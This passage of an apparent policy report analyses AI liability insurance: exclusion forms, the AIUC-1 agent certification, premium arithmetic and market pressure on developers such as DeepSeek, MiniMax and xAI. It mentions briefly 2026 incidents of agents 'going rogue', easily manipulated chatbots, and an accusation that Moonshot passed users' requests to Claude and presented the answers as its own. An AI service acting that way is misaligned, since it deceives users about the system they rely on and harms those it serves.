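Most of insurers' AI risk still comes from policies that never mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. If a policy covers a business against injury claims and doesn't exclude AI, it may have to pay when a chatbot's advice injures someone. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies. The estimate can only be rough, since they also say that many insurers don't ask about their exposure and so have no data on it.

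Silent cover does almost nothing to discipline developers. An insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's chatbot can't charge more for an unsafe one.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions to their policies. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the analytics company Verisk, drafted them. (It has no connection with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.)

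| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as libel. Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search feature made false claims about its business. A small firm whose chatbot defamed a competitor would not be covered for the claim if its policy included CG 40 47 or CG 40 48.

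The forms that exclude generative AI from coverage are short and broad. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, applies to one category of harm and fits on a page. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition includes Claude, Grok and DeepSeek's models, and the form makes no exception for models that have passed safety tests.

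It is unclear how many insurers use these forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't yet know, according to an article carried by Carrier Management. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but he sells cover to replace what the exclusions remove.

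Trout and colleagues report, citing another source, that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how widely insurers use these exclusions, because an insurer can get a form approved and never use it.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes claims about the development of AI as well as its use, so it could leave a developer's directors uninsured against claims about an unsafe model.

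Other insurers now explicitly cover AI, either by adding a clause to an existing policy or by selling a separate one. Trout and colleagues found separate policies with limits of up to $50 million, far less than the largest companies will need. Testudo planned to cover AI errors, defamation, injury, property damage and leaked data, and promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits". Customers will like that, but it gives the insurer less evidence of how careful each company is.

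The agent incidents disclosed in summer 2026 raised further questions about policy wording. Insurers including MSIG and QBE have been reviewing their cyber policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Rooprai and Saini (2026) note that if an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, some insurers may say that no cyber event took place. A company could then be denied cover under its cyber policy because there was no hack, and under its general policy because the loss involved AI.

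### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

Insurers could separate safer products from riskier ones more cheaply if someone else tested them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents and also sells insurance for them. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025).

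Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses use. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* describes a certification process that takes four to eight weeks. The company seeking certification and its auditors define which agent, tools and data to examine, and collect legal, operational and technical documents. Testers then look for invented answers, unsafe use of tools, and vulnerability to attacks. If the agent passes the final audit, the company gets a certificate and a full report.

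Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 sets scores that an agent must reach. AIUC repeats the tests and revises the standard every quarter. The standard also prescribes specific safeguards. To limit invented answers, for example, it calls for filters that check whether the agent's sources support its answers, and for citations that users can see.

Cursor, a widely used coding assistant, has obtained the certificate. PowerToFly reports that its agents went through thousands of tests in about a dozen risk categories.

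Changing an agent's underlying model could affect whether it passes testing, because the testers attack the finished product. Models differ in ways that matter to insurers. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from similarly capable models made by different developers. The results varied greatly, apparently because of the developers' safeguards. But good filters can make up for a weak model, and Trout and colleagues note that two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways. There seem to be no published results for the same agent running on two different models.

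AIUC-1 also has no requirements for the companies that supply the models. An agent could presumably earn the certificate even if its model's developer had published no dangerous-capability tests. The certificate puts pressure on a developer only if its model makes agents harder to certify.

AIUC has a conflict of interest, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to companies that pass. The insurance partly corrects this, because AIUC would lose money if it certified a dangerous agent and had to pay for the damage. However, companies can buy the certificate without the insurance, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out, and AIUC then earns a fee without bearing any of the loss.

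The same interest affects *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC published in July 2026. Its lead author and several of its many co-authors work for AIUC. Others work for Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali, but the co-authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The study recommends more specialist insurance and more standards like AIUC's, and some people in the industry think it exaggerates the danger, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

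The study discloses its conflict of interest where it compares AIUC-1 with other standards. Its warning about silent cover is also easier to believe because insurers with nothing to gain from AIUC's business are adding exclusions for the same reason.

### Would a higher premium change the choice of model?

Suppose the travel company is choosing between two models. An incident with either would cost it $10 million. All the figures here are invented.

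| | Cheaper model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident each year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss each year | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Saving on the price of the model | $300,000 | None |

If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the safer model saves the company $150,000 in premiums but adds $300,000 in fees. The company is $150,000 better off with the cheaper model, so pricing the risk accurately does not change its choice.

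A real insurer would charge more than the expected loss. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many customers having losses at once, and divides the result by one minus the profit margin. With a 25% margin and no other adjustments, the premiums would be about $267,000 and $67,000. The difference would grow to $200,000, which still isn't enough.

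If the premium equals the expected loss, the safer model is cheaper overall for the company only when an incident costs more than $20 million. This suggests that premiums will have the most effect where mistakes are very expensive, as in finance or medicine, and the least effect on ordinary office chatbots.

The premiums in this example also differ by more than insurers usually allow. The safer model gets a 75% discount, but Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for good cyber security and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. A 40% discount on the $200,000 premium would save only $80,000.

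The company's choice could also be bad for everyone else. Suppose an incident does $30 million of damage but the victims can recover only $10 million from the company. The safer model would then prevent $450,000 of expected harm a year, more than the $300,000 it costs, but the insurer would price only the $10 million it might have to pay.

Insurers could deter a company from choosing the cheaper model by refusing to insure its use, even where higher premiums wouldn't. If no insurer would cover the model and the company's partners required insurance, the $300,000 saving wouldn't matter. But an insurer would need good evidence to turn away a customer over its choice of model, and a competitor might accept the business.

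### Too few losses to learn from

The example assumes that the insurer knows the two probabilities, but in reality it would struggle to estimate them from claims. If 100 companies used the cheaper model for a year and another 100 used the safer one, there would be about a 13% chance of no incidents in the first group and about a 39% chance of at least one in the second. The insurer could therefore mistake the safer model for the more dangerous one.

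More years of data would normally help insurers price the risk, but developers replace their models so often that old claims may involve products nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their data on incidents and near misses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats the missing loss data as the first problem to fix.

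Trout and colleagues suggest using tests in place of claims data in the meantime. Insurers could attack a system to learn how bad a failure might be, and run it on realistic tasks to learn how often it fails. This is sensible because the tests examine the current system. But insurers can't read the probability of a claim from a test score, because an agent that gives in to 5% of attacks might face one attack a year or a thousand. They would need claims data to find out which.

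### When every customer loses at once

Insurance depends on most customers not having accidents in the same year. If 100 companies each have a 2% chance of a $10 million loss each year, the expected total is $20 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer with $60 million could pay all the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 100 companies use the same model and one flaw causes all their losses together, the expected total is the same, but each year there is a 1-in-50 chance of a $1 billion bill.

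This is a realistic worry because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of business use of models, according to figures cited by Trout and colleagues. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model and to cover the rest. That would protect insurers, but the travel company's premium would no longer depend on how safe the developer's model is. The company would have to cover losses from a model failure itself, which gives it some reason to choose carefully, but the insurer would no longer be checking the model on its behalf.

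The exclusion would also be hard to apply. Someone would have to work out whether the model or the travel company's software caused the error, which may be impossible without detailed logs.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cause less than $50 billion in losses, and almost none above that. They look to nuclear power as a model. In the United States, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Nuclear operators also own a mutual insurer, and a linked industry body inspects their plants. The best plants get lower premiums, and serious incidents have declined sharply.

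A similar mutual for AI could put pressure on a challenger. If Anthropic and Google had to help pay for a disaster caused by xAI, they would want to know how xAI tested its models and could demand changes. They would have much better information than an ordinary insurer. They might also use the rules to hold back a competitor, so someone independent would have to judge whether the demands were fair. Unless the law required membership, the most careless developer would have the least reason to join.

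A government guarantee can also give a developer less reason to prevent a disaster, because taxpayers will pay for it. Trout and colleagues reply that everyone already expects the government to step in after a catastrophe. An explicit scheme could at least charge developers for that protection.

### Developers that buy no cover

A developer can't lose more than it owns. If a start-up with $50 million causes $10 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and its victims get very little. Limited liability generally protects its shareholders from paying the rest. The start-up therefore has little reason to buy $10 billion of insurance, which would mostly protect other people.

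A rich developer may also go without insurance and pay claims itself. It still has a reason to avoid accidents, but no insurer examines its tests or threatens to withdraw cover.

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends that governments make insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI and impose strict liability for some harms, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The two measures support each other, because strict liability makes insurers more likely to have to pay and compulsory cover ensures that the money is there. American factories offer an encouraging precedent. After the law clarified employers' liability and required them to insure against injuries to workers, injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, partly because insurers sent their own inspectors.

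Compulsory insurance would deal with the start-up's problem, up to the amount the law required. It would also make exclusions harder to use, since a policy that excluded AI wouldn't satisfy the law. But if insurers responded by refusing to cover AI, the requirement would amount to a ban. If they competed for the new customers instead, some would try to win business by asking few questions. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. This would give insurers better evidence and could set a minimum that every insurer had to check.

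An American or European law would have trouble forcing DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, to buy insurance. It could more easily require cover from businesses that use DeepSeek's models, and their insurers could then insist on better filters or a different model. That would protect the businesses' customers but wouldn't put pressure on DeepSeek. The requirement also wouldn't reach a criminal who downloads the weights to write malware. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, the risk that many dangerous-capability tests address.

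## How much pressure challengers feel and what they have changed

Buyers, app stores and insurers can threaten a developer's income. A developer that cares only about profit will do safety work if the business it expects to save is worth more than the work costs. For most challengers, either the threatened business has been small or safety work would have done nothing to save it.

### When safety work pays

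A developer can estimate whether safety work would pay for itself by multiplying the yearly margin from the threatened customers (revenue minus the cost of serving them) by how much the work would raise the chance of keeping them. The work pays for itself if the result is more than its yearly cost.

Suppose a developer earns a margin of $40 million a year from customers who have started asking about safety. It thinks it has a 30% chance of keeping them if it does nothing, and an 80% chance if it strengthens its safeguards and publishes thorough tests. That 50-percentage-point increase is worth an expected $20 million a year, so the developer should do the work if it costs $15 million. The table varies these invented figures.

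| Pressure | Margin at stake | Increase in chance | Value of the work | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear safety condition | $40 million | 50 points | $20 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Vague safety condition | $40 million | 20 points | $8 million | $15 million | No |
| Origin-based ban | $40 million | None | Nothing | $15 million | No |
| Origin-based ban in a larger market | $400 million | None | Nothing | $15 million | No |

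An origin-based ban could cost the developer ten times as much and still give it no reason to make its models safer.

Developers also look for the easiest way to keep their customers. DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores largely by changing how it handled personal data. If a new privacy policy satisfies a customer, the developer gains nothing more from that customer by testing its model for dangerous capabilities.

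The test covers only whether pressure from buyers would be enough reason by itself to invest in safety. It leaves out other reasons, such as the law or concern for the people a model might harm.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek's revenue was about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its total for 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, later reached $1 billion, helped by a price rise (The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*). Both figures come from unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's sales grew rapidly while the government bans of 2025 were in force, though they might have grown even faster without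 the bans.

There doesn't seem to be a public breakdown of DeepSeek's revenue by country. Its cheap models have won customers in the US and other foreign markets, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, so it could lose business there. Federal agencies account for very little of that business. DeepSeek would lose much more if private American companies also dropped it, as the experts quoted by The Star thought they might. Even then, safety work would win back only the customers who had left over safety.

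DeepSeek can also live on its investors' money for some time. It closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion, with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, putting in a controlling share (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The Straits Times reports that it raised about $15 billion in its next round, with the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the biggest investors. That sum is more than 200 times what DeepSeek earned from January to July.

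Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Their investment makes DeepSeek less dependent on foreign customers, but could also make it harder for the company to get off a blacklist based on ownership, such as the one in the No Adversarial AI Act.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, is easier to assess because it is listed in Hong Kong and publishes accounts. It earned $116.6 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, 60.8% of it from outside mainland China (卜, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*). MiniMax has users in more than 230 countries and regions, so not all of that 60.8% came from the West, but foreign buyers who cared about safety could put real pressure on the company.

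However, MiniMax earns little from each sale, with a gross margin of 17.9% (MiniMax, 2026). If foreign sales earned the average margin, their gross profit was about $13 million in six months, or $25 million a year. If every foreign customer made the same demand, and safety work raised the chance of keeping them by 50 percentage points, the work would be worth just under $13 million a year, less than the $15 million it cost in the example.

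The answer changes if recent growth lasts. MiniMax put its annual recurring revenue at $800 million in August, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. At the same foreign share and margin, the work would be worth more than $40 million a year. A challenger that had little to lose by ignoring its foreign customers in the spring might therefore have good reason to listen to them by the autumn. But all of those customers would have to demand safer models, and few customers seem to be doing so.

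MiniMax could also resist pressure for a while. It had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July by selling shares and bonds, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

Some customers pay for capabilities that safety tests treat as dangerous. Z.ai advertises that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software flaws, although it did worse at exploiting the more complex ones (The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*). The ability to find flaws helps companies check their own code, but it can also help criminals break into other people's systems.

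### Earning money from models anyone can download

Developers that publish their weights still have paying customers. Z.ai got 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its online platform and the interface that lets other software use its models, according to 李 in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines fell by more than half. Most customers of its online services presumably pay because running a large model themselves would be expensive and difficult. They could press Z.ai for safer models by threatening to leave, just as they could with a developer that keeps its weights private.

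Developers usually have less to lose when another company hosts their weights, but Moonshot AI is trying to earn revenue from hosts. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that host the model commercially to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. NDTV Profit cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Z.ai is considering similar deals with cloud hosts abroad, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

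Such a fee would give cloud hosts much more influence over open-weight developers. If Amazon sold $100 million of access to K3 in a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $30 million, nearly all of it margin because Amazon would pay for the machines. Amazon could make dangerous-capability tests a condition of the deal. If running the tests raised Moonshot's chance of getting the deal by 50 percentage points, they would be worth $15 million to Moonshot, just enough to cover their cost in the example. DeepSeek lets others host its models for free, so a host has no payment to withhold.

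Hosts have another reason to ask questions before they sign. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly passing users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. If this is true, some buyers who tested Moonshot's service were partly testing Claude. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot had not yet publicly addressed the accusation.

Even a host with strong influence can affect only future models and the copies it runs. If Moonshot discovered that K3 could help someone build a weapon, it could add a filter to its own service and ask its partners to do the same, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

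### xAI as part of SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.6 billion, more than its Starlink satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). xAI now appears to have a lot to lose.

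But most of that money came from renting out computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX also credits its purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of Grok by businesses and consumers, but neither article gives a separate figure for Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the computing infrastructure is valuable whichever models run on it. The ease of manipulating Grok gives customers who rent servers little reason to leave.

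As a result, Anthropic, which has the best safety grades in the industry, helps fund a competitor with some of the worst. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, an unofficial repost of a news story.

The US government's contracts with xAI are small by comparison. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million of its 2025 award in a single quarter, that would be less than 3% of the AI business's revenue. The government also buys rocket launches from SpaceX, which in theory gives it far more influence, but it needs those launches, and threatening to stop buying them over a chatbot's safeguards would be hard to justify.

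Investors could try to apply pressure instead. The same news story reports that a group of nonprofits warned before SpaceX went public that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for shareholders. SpaceX's filing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. But disclosing a risk doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. SpaceX also told investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes. Other shareholders can sell their shares, but so far the company's growth has given them a reason to hold on.

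### A leader that sells to businesses

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and had annualised revenue of about $65 billion by the middle of 2026. If buyers who account for 1% of that revenue threatened to leave over safety, they would put $650 million in yearly sales at risk. Even at MiniMax's thin margin, those sales would earn about $116 million a year, so safety work that raised the chance of keeping those buyers by 50 percentage points would be worth about $58 million a year.

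The cost of testing a model depends mainly on the model, not on how many people buy it. A leading developer can spread that cost over more customers, so it can justify far more safety work than a challenger even if both companies' customers care equally about safety. This could explain part of the gap in safety grades, but probably not most of it. Anthropic's founders intended safety to be the company's purpose before it had any customers, and business customers don't seem to have left the leading developers after the agent incidents of 2026.

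### What the developers changed, and why

| Change | Date | Sign of buyer or partner pressure | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek joins voluntary safety commitments in China | December 2024 | None | Chinese policy and industry norms |
| xAI publishes a draft safety framework | February 2025 | Little | A promise at the 2024 Seoul AI summit |
| Perplexity and Microsoft retrain copies of DeepSeek's R1 | February and April 2025 | Strong, but on the companies offering the copies | Publicity about censorship |
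| DeepSeek lets Korean users refuse data transfers | April 2025 | The app's absence from the stores | Privacy law |
| xAI publishes test results in model cards | From August 2025 | Possible | Criticism from researchers, and EU rules |
| xAI limits edits to pictures of real people | January 2026 | Apple rejected updates | Investigations and public anger |

The Chinese commitments came from an industry alliance and included testing models for weaknesses before release. DeepSeek joined before any of the bans on its products, so the bans can't have been the reason. Since 2023, China has also required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their services. The assessment focuses heavily on political content, so passing it doesn't show that a model refuses to help with weapons or hacking.

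Whatever DeepSeek promised in China, it still published no dangerous-capability results for V4, and doing so wouldn't have lifted any of the bans.

xAI has changed more on paper. At the Seoul summit, it and other developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI released a draft in time for that summit and a revised version in August. It also agreed in July to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. These dates fit public promises and European law better than pressure from customers.

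The model cards are harder to explain. xAI began publishing safety results after researchers publicly criticised it for releasing Grok without any, and about a month before GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies. The prospect of that sale may have contributed, since a company hoping to sell to the government would want to look responsible. But GSA's rules at the time didn't require results on biology or hacking, while the researchers had asked for them. The criticism is probably the better explanation, with the EU code adding to the pressure.

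Apple's rejections of Grok fit the break-even test well, though they were not the only pressure on xAI at the time. xAI risked losing its iPhone users, Apple wanted a specific improvement, and restricting an image tool probably cost far less than developing a safer model.

None of this amounts to steady progress, since xAI still got an F in the summer 2026 Index.

Other companies made some of the clearest changes to DeepSeek's models. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Microsoft released a version it had retrained to answer such questions and produce less harmful material. US customers had obvious reasons to want these versions, so buyer pressure probably influenced the companies selling them, but DeepSeek itself didn't have to do anything.

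Such fixes may even reduce the pressure on DeepSeek, because buyers who can get a safer version from Microsoft have less reason to demand one from DeepSeek.

### Do bans push challengers towards markets that ask less?

A developer that can replace lost customers has less at stake. If the developer in the first example could make up $25 million of its $40 million margin by selling in countries where nobody asks about safety, only $15 million would remain at stake. The same safety work would then be worth $7.5 million, half its cost. Easier sales elsewhere could therefore cause pressure in one market to fail, even if the condition was clear and fair.

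MiniMax's accounts show some movement towards its home market. Mainland China's share of its revenue rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in a year, 卜 reports. But its foreign revenue more than tripled over the same period, so it doesn't seem to be retreating from foreign markets. The American and other bans also mainly targeted DeepSeek, and a boom in Chinese demand would explain MiniMax's figures even without the bans.

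Chinese models have also kept a large share of US companies' usage on OpenRouter. They accounted for more than 30% of the tokens these companies used every week from early February 2026, and at times as much as 46%, according to CNBC figures quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around for cheap models, so the share across all US companies is probably lower. The figures are also little evidence of the DHS order's effect, because the order became public only in October.

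Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks Washington can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies but can't contain their wider use, because their weights are open and anyone can run them. He also accuses Washington of trying to raise the compliance costs and political risks for American companies that choose these models. A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in describing the ban as futile, but Ma's point about open weights is sound.

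A developer that turned to China might not face fewer demands, because China's rules on what a chatbot can say about politics are much stricter than America's. But following these rules could take up the developer's time and money without making its models any less useful to hackers.

The risk of diversion is another argument against permanent bans, because a developer that can never return to a market has little reason to keep preparing to meet its standards.

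### Do safety demands protect the leaders?

Safety requirements can also put small developers at a disadvantage. A yearly cost of $15 million is 1.5% of a $1 billion margin but 37.5% of a $40 million one. If every buyer required the same expensive audit, some challengers would stop trying to sell to them, and the leaders would face less competition. A leader might therefore support strict requirements whether or not they improved safety.

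This objection is much more persuasive for a small start-up than for the challengers discussed here. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, so $15 million a year would be about 2.5% of its research budget at that rate. For DeepSeek, it would be about a thousandth of what it raised in its latest round. They can afford to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but they mostly lack customers who would pay them more, or stay longer, because they had done it.

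Buyers can also make the requirements cheaper to meet without weakening them. They could accept one shared set of test results instead of each sending a questionnaire, and require dangerous-capability tests only from developers whose models are powerful enough to need them. A government testing body could run some of the tests itself, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models. The developer would then pay mainly to fix any problems found. Government testing is especially practical for open-weight models, which testers can download without the developer's help.
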